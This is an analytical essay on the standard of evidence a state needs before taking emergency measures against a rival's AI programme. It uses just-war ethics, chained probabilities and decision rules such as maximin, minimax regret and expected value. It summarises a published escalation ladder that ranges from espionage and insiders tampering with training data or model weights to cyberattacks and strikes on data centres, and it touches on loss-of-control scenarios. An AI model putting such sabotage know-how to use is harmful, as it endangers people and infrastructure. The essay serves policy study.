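# How much evidence a state needs before declaring an emergency over a rival's AI

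## What a state must show when it declares an emergency over a rival's AI

States sometimes claim that a danger is so great that it entitles them to do things they would normally have no right to do, such as taking over private firms, setting aside safety law, sabotaging another country's industry or striking first. A state may one day make this claim about artificial intelligence. Suppose an intelligence agency tells its government that a rival may be a year away from an AI system powerful enough to dominate other countries. Officials have satellite pictures, some intercepted messages and perhaps a source inside a laboratory, but they cannot examine the system because nobody has finished building it. They must decide how sure they need to be before emergency measures are justified.

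In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to treat a rival's vastly superior AI as a severe national security emergency and to act against it. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of Scale AI, a data company.) Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they distinguish two sizes of advantage it might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks their power grids and other infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize those deterrents, for instance by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

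A *decisive AI capability* is AI that would let its holder overpower or coerce other major states without effective resistance. A strategic monopoly clearly fits this definition. Subnuclear dominance is harder to classify, because a state with a working nuclear arsenal can still answer coercion with a threat of its own. Whether that threat amounts to effective resistance depends on who is coercing whom, and over what. An agency that warns of "dominant" AI could mean either one, so officials should first find out which it means.

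*Credence* is how probable a person or a state thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. An *emergency measure* is an act that only the emergency could justify. A *false alarm* occurs when officials declare an emergency but the rival is not close to a decisive capability. A *missed threat* occurs when officials fail to act and the rival is close to such a capability and would use it.

### Walzer's two conditions

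The best-known account of when an emergency can override a moral rule comes from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) uses Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that may permit a state to break the ordinary moral rules of war, even the rule against deliberately killing civilians. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", so one that is grave but distant, or imminent but minor, does not qualify.

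Walzer insists on asking how serious a danger is, as well as how close, because people at war rarely agree on seriousness and are tempted to judge by closeness alone. His example is the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that it matters what the man, or the country, stands to lose. A country with its back to the wall might face a small loss of territory, a heavy indemnity, or the murder of millions. Baldwin's mistake would be easy to repeat with AI. If officials say only that a rival is "a year away", they have described how close the danger is, but not whether the rival's success would mean lost export markets, a weaker position in negotiations, or subjugation.

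Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, found four different answers in Walzer's writings to the question of how horrifying the danger must be. From the gravest down, they are: a threat to morality itself; an age of barbarism in which conquerors exterminate or enslave whole peoples; the extermination or enslavement of a single nation; and a threat to "the survival and freedom" of a political community. Primoratz would accept only the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. In his view, the loss of political independence, however deplorable, cannot justify deliberately killing civilians. By contrast, Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's exemption as "tightly cabined".

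Hendrycks and colleagues write that a strategic monopoly would let a state reshape world affairs on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might keep a totalitarian regime in power permanently. That could count as a supreme emergency under Walzer's broadest wording, but not under Primoratz's unless people also faced massacre or expulsion. A government that means to invoke a supreme emergency therefore has to say in some detail what it fears the rival will *do*.

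On closeness, Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, finds two requirements in Walzer's word "imminent". The danger must be present and real, so that fear of a future danger is not enough, and it must leave leaders no alternative. Taken strictly, the first requirement would rule out every AI emergency of the kind described above, because a system that does not yet exist is a future danger. The state could declare an emergency only once the rival had the system, and if the system were decisive, the declaration would come too late to help.

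A defender of the AI emergency might borrow from another part of Walzer's book, on when a state may strike first. There Walzer looks for a "sufficient threat", and one sign of it is that waiting greatly magnifies the risk. On this reading, how close a danger is depends on how much time remains to act, so a blow that is a year off can be close if the last chance to prevent it comes next month. This reading seems better for AI, but officials must then also show that the chance will really disappear and that they could not act just as well in six months with better information.

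Even if both conditions are clear enough, they concern only the facts. They require that the danger be close and of a horrifying kind, but they don't set how sure a government must be of either. Walzer knew this. His central case is Britain's decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities, in a campaign that killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. He imagines himself in power and assumes that without the bombers Germany's eventual defeat would become far less probable. He declines to put numbers on the probabilities. He does not know what they were, and he doubts that different figures, unless they were very different, would change the moral argument. Yet he also holds that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was, though he does not name the level of certainty required.

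Walzer describes how a responsible leader would behave rather than how much evidence is enough. The leader studies the case closely, takes the best advice available, looks for alternatives, and checks that the fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving. The leader must then "wager" a crime that is certain against an immeasurable evil. Primoratz rejects the wager because it focuses on the enormity of the threat and neglects that of the killing. He adds a third condition, that the measure must be the only way to avert the danger, and requires very strong reasons to believe both that it will work and that nothing else will. Without such reasons, he argues, a government must hold back even when its situation is desperate. This standard is close to what moralists have long called moral certainty, though Primoratz doesn't give a number either.

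In Walzer's own example, the British did not know whether bombing would work. They were sure of the threat, because by the summer of 1940 German armies had overrun France, and Germany clearly had a powerful army and would use it to subjugate others. In 1942 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought that bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by the following year, and a group of scientists sharply attacked his calculations. Bellamy goes further and argues that better alternatives to killing civilians always exist, including in 1940. Officials facing an AI emergency would also not know whether their response would work. In addition, they would not know whether the rival can build the weapon, what the weapon would do, or what the rival intends.

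### A ladder of measures

How much evidence the officials need also depends on what they want to do. Their options range from acts that hardly need an emergency as justification to acts of war.

| Measure | What the state does | Who bears the harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence collection | Puts more analysts, satellites and agents onto the rival's AI work | Few people: some lost privacy, perhaps a diplomatic quarrel |
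| Crash programme | Pours money, chips and scientists into getting there first | Taxpayers and neglected research; everyone, if haste causes an accident or the rival panics |
| Suspending safety rules or commandeering firms | Lifts legal limits on its own developers, or takes control of them | Citizens whom the rules protected; owners and staff of the firms |
| Sabotage | Secretly damages the rival's chips, data or training runs | The rival's firms and workers; bystanders on the same networks or power supply |
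| Armed attack | Destroys data centres by force | The people at the site, and everyone caught in a war that follows |

Others have already written about the upper part of the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose that the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, divide it into finer steps. The first is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles or bombs, and finally wider hostilities. They also recall earlier proposals for armed attack on a rival's technology. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet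 Union.

The middle of the ladder also has advocates. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version in which the government would invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, and send AI chips to a compound in the desert. They oppose the idea, arguing that China could watch the site by satellite and would respond. They also fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of their own AI rather than fall behind.

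So the order of the ladder is rough. A crash programme looks like a domestic matter, but a hurried one could endanger more people than a single well-aimed act of sabotage. Sabotage still ranks higher because of the rights at stake as well as the expected harm. The state deliberately damages someone else's property in another country without that country's consent. Armed attack ranks highest on both rights and expected harm.

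The five responses should not all require the same evidence, because some do much more harm than others if the alarm is false. If the state has only collected more intelligence, it has wasted some money and can stop, and it may have discovered that the alarm was false. If it has bombed a data centre, it has killed people who were threatening no one, and a later correction does nothing for them. A rumour from a half-reliable source is a good enough reason to look more closely, but a single standard low enough to allow that would also allow bombing on a rumour. A single standard strict enough for bombing would forbid the state to investigate until it already had the evidence it was looking for.

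In a preface he added in 2006, Walzer makes a related distinction between war and forceful containment, such as the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that outside powers imposed on Iraq after 1991. Stopping ships and bombing radar stations are legally acts of war, but Walzer thinks they are easier to justify than an invasion because they lack "war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". He asks for a reasonable perception of the danger that a brutal and aggressive regime poses to justify forceful containment, and for much more to justify war. He also denies governments the right to be optimistic about the harm a war will do when other people will bear the risk.

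His distinction does not settle where AI sabotage belongs. A cyberattack that ruins a training run might remain a dispute between intelligence services. But the attacker cannot decide alone that its attack falls short of war, because the victim might see it as the start of one, particularly if the victim believes its survival depends on that training run.

No single moral test covers the whole ladder, either. Walzer wrote his supreme emergency test for states already at war that are considering killing civilians on purpose. A government that wants to strike a data centre in peacetime must first ask whether it may start a war at all, and the relevant test is Walzer's "sufficient threat". A government that wants to suspend its own safety rules puts its own citizens at risk, and Walzer wrote neither test with them in mind. His two conditions for a supreme emergency are at most a guide to the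 kind of danger that could excuse suspending the rules.

### Four links in the claim

"The rival is a year from a decisive capability and we must act" sounds like one claim. It is at least four:

- (a) The rival will have the system within a year.
- (b) The system would give it decisive power.
- (c) It would use that power to subjugate others.
- (d) The proposed measure would prevent this.

The threat consists of (a), (b) and (c) together. If any of them is false, the danger for which officials would be declaring an emergency does not exist, though there may still be something to worry about. Link (d) is about the measure and partly overlaps with Primoratz's third condition. It needs a separate estimate because a threat can be real even if the plan for dealing with it is useless.

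Here is an example with numbers. They are illustrative and come from no intelligence estimate. Suppose the officials' credence in (a) is 0.30. Supposing that the rival does build the system, their credence that it would be decisive is 0.50. Supposing that it is decisive, their credence that the rival would use it to subjugate others is again 0.50. Then their credence in the threat as a whole is

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.075.

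Now take a particular measure, and suppose that if the threat is real the measure has a 0.40 chance of preventing it. The credence that the state faces a threat which this measure would avert is

0.075 × 0.40 = 0.03.

If a thousand governments were in this position, all with well-calibrated probability estimates, the rival would get its system within the year in 300 cases. The system would be decisive in 150 of those, and in 75 of those the rival would use it for subjugation. If all thousand governments took the measure, it would save 30 of them.

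In 850 of the remaining cases, the rival was not close to a decisive capability, so the declaration was a false alarm. In another 75, the rival was close to one but would not have used it to subjugate anybody. These are not false alarms as defined above, but there was no threat to avert, so the measure harmed people for nothing. In the other 45, the threat was real and the measure failed. Altogether, 970 of the thousand governments caused whatever harm the measure involves without preventing any subjugation.

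A 3 per cent chance of averting subjugation could plainly justify more satellite time. Whether it could justify an armed attack depends on how bad the attack and subjugation would each be, and on the rule the state uses to compare them. The multiplication shows that the 30 per cent figure officials began with was ten times too large for the decision they faced.

Each credence is conditional on the earlier links holding. Anyone who forgets this will miscalculate, because the links are often related. For example, if the rival's army runs the AI project, both success within a year (the army can requisition chips) and hostile use may be more probable. The officials should then revise both figures, and the product may rise quickly.

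The other one concerns (d). Primoratz asks whether anything else would work, and a credence that the measure would succeed does not answer that question. Suppose a gentler measure, such as a public warning combined with better defences at home, had a 0.35 chance of preventing the same threat. The harsher measure would then add only 0.05 to that chance, and 0.075 × 0.05 is less than 0.004. Officials who present a plan for sabotage with "a 40 per cent chance of success" also need to give the chance of preventing the threat without sabotage.

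Splitting a claim into links can make it look weaker than it is, because anyone can lower a probability by adding steps and slightly underestimating each one. If the right figures for (a) to (c) were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.65, the probability of the threat would be about 0.17, more than double the original answer, although no single figure would have changed by more than 0.15. This is a reason to estimate each link carefully and to try a range of figures. Separate estimates are still better than a single overall impression, in which a vivid report about (a) can easily be taken as evidence for the other links.

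The list can also omit dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a rival that loses control of its AI as much as one that keeps it, and an uncontrolled system could threaten everybody whatever the rival intended. That danger does not depend on (c). A government worried about it should set out a second chain, with its own links and evidence, rather than raise the figure for (c) to account for it.

### Why progress towards the system is not enough

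Most reports about a rival's AI concern link (a). They cover chip purchases, new data centres, the hiring of well-known researchers, a model's surprising test results or a leaked schedule. Such reports can be accurate and important without establishing that there is an emergency.

Suppose an excellent new source raises the credence in (a) from 0.30 to 0.90. That raises the credence in the threat to 0.225. If the rival then announces the system and proves that it works, (a) is certain. The credence in the threat is then 0.25, and the credence in a threat that the measure would avert is 0.10. Neither figure can rise further until officials learn more about the other links, however much evidence they gather about the rival's schedule.

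Link (b) depends on conditions outside the rival's laboratory, including whether other states are only a few months behind with systems of their own, whether nuclear forces would survive, and how long it would take to turn highly capable software into working weapons. A rival could meet every date on its schedule and still find that its lead had made its economy richer without giving it the power to dictate to anyone.

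Link (c) is about intention, on which the ethics of war gives more guidance. For a "sufficient threat", Walzer requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. He contrasts this with an older view, which he finds in the eighteenth-century jurist Vattel, that a neighbour's growing power and earlier signs of ambition could be enough. Walzer wants current and particular signs, and holds that fear alone gives no right to strike first. He does not count boastful speeches, nor does he count the military preparation typical of an arms race unless it breaks a limit that the parties have openly or tacitly agreed on.

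Walzer's model case is the Six Day War of June 1967, which Israel began. In the preceding weeks Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Its president had also announced that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the war, but he judges the Israeli strike legitimate because of what Egypt had said and done. An AI project that is merely on schedule looks much more like growing power than like Egypt's conduct in May 1967. An ultimatum, or orders to prepare the system for use against particular countries, would be closer to that conduct.

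One serious reply is that troops in a desert are visible and take weeks to move, while a rival with a decisive AI might show no hostile sign until it acted, and might act within hours. A rival that is harmless this year could also have new leaders with different intentions next year, and still have the system. On this view, a state should attend to what its rival *could* do. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to expect governments to reason this way, since they predict that some leaders will consider attacking data centres if the alternative is to leave national survival permanently at risk.

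The reply justifies a higher figure for (c), perhaps a much higher one, but it doesn't justify leaving (c) out. Even if the officials put (c) at 1, meaning that anybody with decisive power would certainly abuse it, the other illustrative figures give a threat of 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. The officials would also find it hard to apply that assumption only to the rival. The chapter *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether Walzer's idea applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could invoke it too. If being close to a decisive AI is enough to make a state a target, then a state that responds to the alarm with a crash programme makes itself a target, and the rival's analysts will have good evidence for their own link (a).

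## Preparing for the worst case

A government that cannot put trustworthy numbers on these links may want a rule that doesn't need them. The simplest such rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call it *maximin* because it maximizes the minimum. Officials only need to list the possible outcomes and rank them, because the probability of each outcome doesn't affect the choice.

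In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A either wins the chooser $100 or gets him shot. Option B brings him either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin he must choose B, because a slap is better than a bullet, and that seems sensible if he knows nothing about the chances. If he learns that A carries only a one in ten million chance of a bullet and that B will almost certainly bring the slap, A looks better to most people, but maximin still requires B.

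### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet and others told Vice President Dick Cheney that al-Qaeda's leaders had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to *Worst-Case Scenarios*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's 2008 London Review of Books piece on a book by Sunstein, one of the scientists had chaired Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that this man's organization once offered Libya help with nuclear weapons. Tenet and the others did not know whether it had made al-Qaeda the same offer.

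Cheney said in the briefing that the government needed a different way to think about "a low probability, high impact event", according to The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*. He later said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". He added that it was not about "our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence". The journalist Ron Suskind reads this later exchange aloud from his book in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

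Under Cheney's doctrine, once officials put the probability of a threat at 1 per cent or more, they were to act as if it were certain, though they did not have to believe that it was. In the running example, the credence in the threat is 0.075, more than seven times the threshold, so officials would respond as if it were 1. If a thousand governments each faced a threat with a probability of exactly 1 per cent, all of them would respond in full, and about 990 would be responding to a threat that did not exist.

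Unlike maximin, the doctrine sets a minimum probability. It also leaves out what the response itself might do, which maximin includes. The National Security Strategy of September 2002, which McMahan quotes at length in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, has the same gap. It warns that a greater threat means a greater "risk of inaction", but the passage does not mention the risk of action. Waldron points out that people who would allow torture to find a ticking nuclear bomb usually assume that the bomb exists and that the prisoner knows where it is, whereas under the doctrine a small chance of both would be enough. The doctrine would also have justified invading Iraq on a small chance that it had the weapons, and Waldron puts the Iraqi deaths from that invasion in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

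No government could follow the doctrine consistently, either. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1 per cent threat as a certainty, so it must have chosen among such threats by a standard that the doctrine doesn't supply. Maximin has a similar problem. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious dangers with probabilities as high as 90 per cent. If it spends whatever it takes to prevent even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for dangers that are almost certain.

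### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

Even without Cheney's argument, there is a good case for worst-case reasoning when nobody knows the probabilities, one of the possible losses is permanent, and the cost of preventing it is bearable. A country can recover from wasting part of its budget, but not from permanent domination. People buy fire insurance for much the same reason.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two ideas that could support preparing for the worst case. One is ambiguity-aversion, the idea that we should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable when we cannot give an outcome a sharp probability. The other is risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Neither idea necessarily leads to maximin. An ambiguity-averse official who thinks that the probability of the threat lies between 0.075 and 0.17 would act as if it were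 0.17, but would have no reason to act as if it were 1. She would also have to be equally pessimistic about the chance that her own measure will go wrong.

Gardiner tries to say when maximin itself is defensible. He is defending a *precautionary principle*, the idea that a government should guard against a serious harm before it has proof that the harm will occur. He adapts three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them roughly as follows:

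- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or such knowledge is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Officials watching a rival's AI programme know something about the probabilities, though they know more about its schedule than about the other links. Sunstein calls this kind of partial knowledge bounded uncertainty. An analyst might know, for example, that a probability lies between 1 and 5 per cent, but not where in that range. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation, though he wonders how anyone could choose between 10 and 60 per cent for the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years.

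Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that such ignorance exists, arguing that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this would not make those probabilities well founded. He seems right. However, a government that claims complete ignorance can no longer tell its citizens that the threat is likely.

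Whether the second condition holds depends on the measure the state takes. It gives up very little by buying more satellites, but bombing a data centre sacrifices a great deal, and most of the loss falls on other people. Rawls had in mind a chooser who gives up his own gains, so if officials care little about the lives of foreign technicians, that hardly helps to justify killing them. The scholar Jonathan Aldred offers a stricter reading, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Subjugation might be such an outcome, but so might a nuclear war.

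The third condition, that the rejected options could end in an unacceptable outcome, looks easier to meet. "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and no government would accept that willingly. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the worst outcome of the chosen option must also be acceptable. For intelligence collection, it plausibly is. If an armed attack could start a nuclear war, it fails this test, and a state using maximin would be choosing between two intolerable outcomes.

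So the conditions best fit the mildest measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out a common argument for such measures. (Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government has not prepared, dangerous systems may come into use without safeguards. If it does not arrive until 2050, the government has only invested early in testing, technical talent and monitoring, which would be useful anyway.

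Despite his doubts, Sunstein ends by endorsing strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He writes that if we take too many precautions, so be it. Excessive precaution is much easier to accept when it means monitoring than when it means an air strike.

### How a remote disaster reverses the verdict

A table shows how maximin works in a simple case. Subjugation is a loss of 100 in arbitrary units, and taking the measure is a loss of 1. The measure is assumed, for now, to always prevent subjugation.

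| | Threat is real | Threat is not real | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | **100** |

A state following maximin would compare the entries in the last column and choose to act, even if the threat had a probability of one in a million.

Acting could itself bring disaster. An attack might start a war, or a crash programme might produce an AI system that nobody can control. Suppose the chance is remote, but the disaster would add a loss of 100 to the loss of 1 from the measure.

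| | Threat is real | Threat is not real | Acting brings a war or an uncontrolled AI | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 1 | 101 | **101** |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 or 0, depending on the threat | **100** |

Under maximin, the state should now do nothing. The table doesn't include the probability of the new disaster, so the answer is the same whether that probability is one in ten or one in a billion. Yet if the disaster's total harm were 99 instead of 101, the state should act again, however probable the disaster was, and no official can compare a war with a subjugation that precisely.

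The state's loss can reach 101 even without a war. In the running example, the measure has only a 0.40 chance of preventing a real threat. If it fails, the state bears the loss from the measure as well as the loss from subjugation, for a total of 101. On these numbers, maximin taken strictly rules out any measure that carries a loss of its own and might fail, even an extra satellite.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an environmental example with the same structure, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do nothing, and the chemical would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. The worst outcome is a loss of 17 with treatment, because the lake may die anyway, and 12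 without it, so maximin favors leaving the lake untreated. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice. The same reasoning would presumably count against a government's proposal to use sabotage as a precaution.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) makes a broader objection to a strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. He argues that every option carries such risks, so the principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and long tests of a new drug protect some patients while others die waiting for it. Maximin does not cause quite this kind of paralysis, since it always selects the option with the least bad worst case or declares a tie, but the option it selects can depend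 entirely on whether somebody has thought of one more disaster.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein criticizes an unusually crude version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, they say, and in many historical cases the harms of regulating and of not regulating were far from equal. This is a fair answer about asbestos, but it works less well for measures at the top of the ladder, where acting could start a war between nuclear powers.

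The same problem arises in the ethics of emergencies. In *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, Sandin (2008) notes that Walzer elsewhere allows leaders to do whatever is necessary to avert the disaster, provided they do not cause a worse one. Sandin asks how leaders could know they are meeting this condition when emergencies are usually urgent and chaotic.

### Which outcomes are plausible enough to count

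The natural way to defend maximin is to exclude far-fetched outcomes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner asks for "realistic" outcomes, and others use the legal term *de minimis*, for matters too small to notice. Sunstein's strong principle also requires a minimal level of scientific plausibility. Without such a filter, anyone could overturn a decision by inventing a worse catastrophe.

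But calling an outcome unrealistic makes a claim about its probability. Sunstein notices this puzzle in Gardiner's account, which applies maximin when nobody can assign probabilities, yet asks people to set aside outcomes that are too improbable. Sunstein suggests that Gardiner must mean we sometimes know one likelihood is trivial without knowing the others. For example, the scientists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set off a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere, and ruled it out by calculation. Officials have no comparable calculation for a rival's response to sabotage.

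The bioethicist David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. He considers a threat plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, based on criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent, even if the threat is almost impossible. This avoids the puzzle, but the case for attacking still fails. A war that begins when one nuclear power bombs another's laboratories is coherent and has many analogies in history. If almost impossible outcomes may count, this one surely does, and by the table, the state should do nothing.

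A defender of maximin could use a numerical cut-off instead. Suppose the officials ignore every outcome with a probability below 0.01, and assume again that the measure never fails. The threat counts, because its probability is 0.075. If the officials put the probability that their attack leads to a catastrophic war at 0.009, they may ignore the war, and under maximin they should attack. If they put it at 0.011, the war counts and they should not attack. The result also depends on how the officials describe the outcomes. They might give "war" a probability of 0.02 and then divide it into immediate retaliation, slow escalation and the entry of a third country, each with a probability below 0.01.

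Officials who turned to maximin because nobody could estimate the probabilities still have to estimate them well enough to say whether each outcome falls above or below the probability cutoff. They then ignore the rest of the information in those estimates. If they can defend an estimate of 0.009 rather than 0.011, they can also look for the break-even credence, the probability at which a measure's expected benefit equals its expected cost.

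A more technical objection comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who claims to have proved that every serious precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Defenders answer that his proof assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least some idea of their relative likelihood, all of which people lack when they need precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* makes that answer harder to defend by extending Peterson's results to cases of deep uncertainty and to values that cannot be compared.

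### Choosing by regret

*Minimax regret* is another rule that does not require probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the best option's would have been in the same circumstances. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains maximum regret as the furthest that an action could fall short of the best one. A state following the rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. To do so, it must know how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes.

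| Circumstances | Cost of acting | Cost of doing nothing | Regret of acting | Regret of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat is real, measure works | 1 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Threat is real, measure fails | 101 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| No threat, no war | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No threat, acting starts a war | 101 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

Without the last row, the greatest regret is 1 for acting and 99 for doing nothing, so following the rule means acting. This is an improvement on maximin, which would rule out a measure just because it might fail. In Hansson's example, following the rule would mean treating the lake. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer the rule because it gives weight to the benefits a government would forgo and can justify a precaution of uncertain effectiveness if the damage without it would be large enough.

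The last row describes a war that begins with a false alarm. Its regret is 101, more than 99, so the rule now favors doing nothing, again no matter how unlikely such a war is. Minimax regret avoids one of maximin's difficulties but not the more serious one. Its users also have to decide whether the last row is plausible enough to belong in the table.

### Worst cases in the AI race

Recent advice to assume the worst about AI is often about planning. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans, and they urge Washington to plan for a geopolitical crisis driven by AI. Planning for the worst is much easier to defend than attacking on the same assumption, because the worst outcome of making a plan is usually mild and officials don't have to use it.

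Preparing for the worst case works differently in a race, because the step one side takes as a precaution is what the other side fears most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this situation. Under standard theory, a company facing a costly, irreversible and very uncertain investment should wait. In a race to AGI, the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, because the model assumes that the winner gains decisive strategic dominance. An AI catastrophe would harm both sides whoever caused it, so in the model it cancels out when each side compares moving now with waiting, and a higher chance of catastrophe does not slow the race. The cancellation seems to depend on each state thinking that its own decision to race hardly changes the chance of catastrophe, and that is doubtful when there are only two or three leading competitors.

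*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats Hendrycks and colleagues' fear that officials would rather risk losing control of their AI than fall behind, and warns that some might take this gamble even at the risk of "omnicide". Officials might call this preparing for the worst, but it does not follow from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Extinction is worse than losing to a rival, so if a country could avoid the risk of extinction by staying out of the race, maximin would favor staying out, even if that meant losing. If the rival will race anyway and might lose control of its own system, extinction is the worst outcome of both options, and maximin favors neither. Worst-case reasoning clearly favors racing only if officials ignore the worst case of racing.

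Other critics question how bad it would be to lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), observe that losing would be much less bad if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. In the tables' terms, they doubt that 100 is the right figure for the harm from a rival's success. A government cannot justify 100 by pointing out that it is the worst figure anyone has suggested, since its opponents could also choose the worst figure suggested for the harm from a war.

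*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes the deterrence proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If this is right, then by any standard an armed attack could plausibly lead to a disastrous war, and a government that consistently prepared for the worst would have to take that risk into account.

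## Weighing the expected costs of acting, not acting and waiting

Officials who are willing to use their probability estimates can compare the *expected value* of each option. They calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100 then counts the same as a certain loss of 10. The unlikely war that reversed the choice under maximin still counts against an attack, but only in proportion to its probability.

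### How sure a juror should be

The simplest formula of this kind comes from legal theory. In a 1968 article, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* summarizes, the legal scholar John Kaplan used decision theory to ask how sure jurors should be before they convict. Jurors who wanted only to minimize mistakes would convict whenever guilt was more probable than innocence. But most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and will accept more wrongful acquittals to have fewer wrongful convictions.

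Let P be the probability of guilt, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. Acquittal is a mistake only if the defendant is guilty, so its expected harm is P × Dg. Conviction is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − P) × Di. Jurors should convict when acquittal has the greater expected harm:

P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di, which is the same as P > Di / (Di + Dg).

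If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, roughly the "preponderance of the evidence" that civil courts require. If a false conviction is 10 times worse than a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, about 0.91. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) gets the same figure for murder by treating a false conviction as worse in proportion to the punishment the innocent person would suffer. If every three years in prison count as one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence makes a false conviction 10 times as bad as a false acquittal.

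For an emergency, a false alarm takes the place of the false conviction and a missed threat that of the false acquittal:

break-even credence = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed threat).

If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even credence is 0.01. Cheney's one percent doctrine can therefore be read as a claim about stakes, namely that a nuclear attack by al-Qaeda would be at least 99 times as bad as a needless response. That is believable if the response is to question some scientists, but much harder to believe if it is an invasion. If a missed threat is four times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even credence rises to 0.20.

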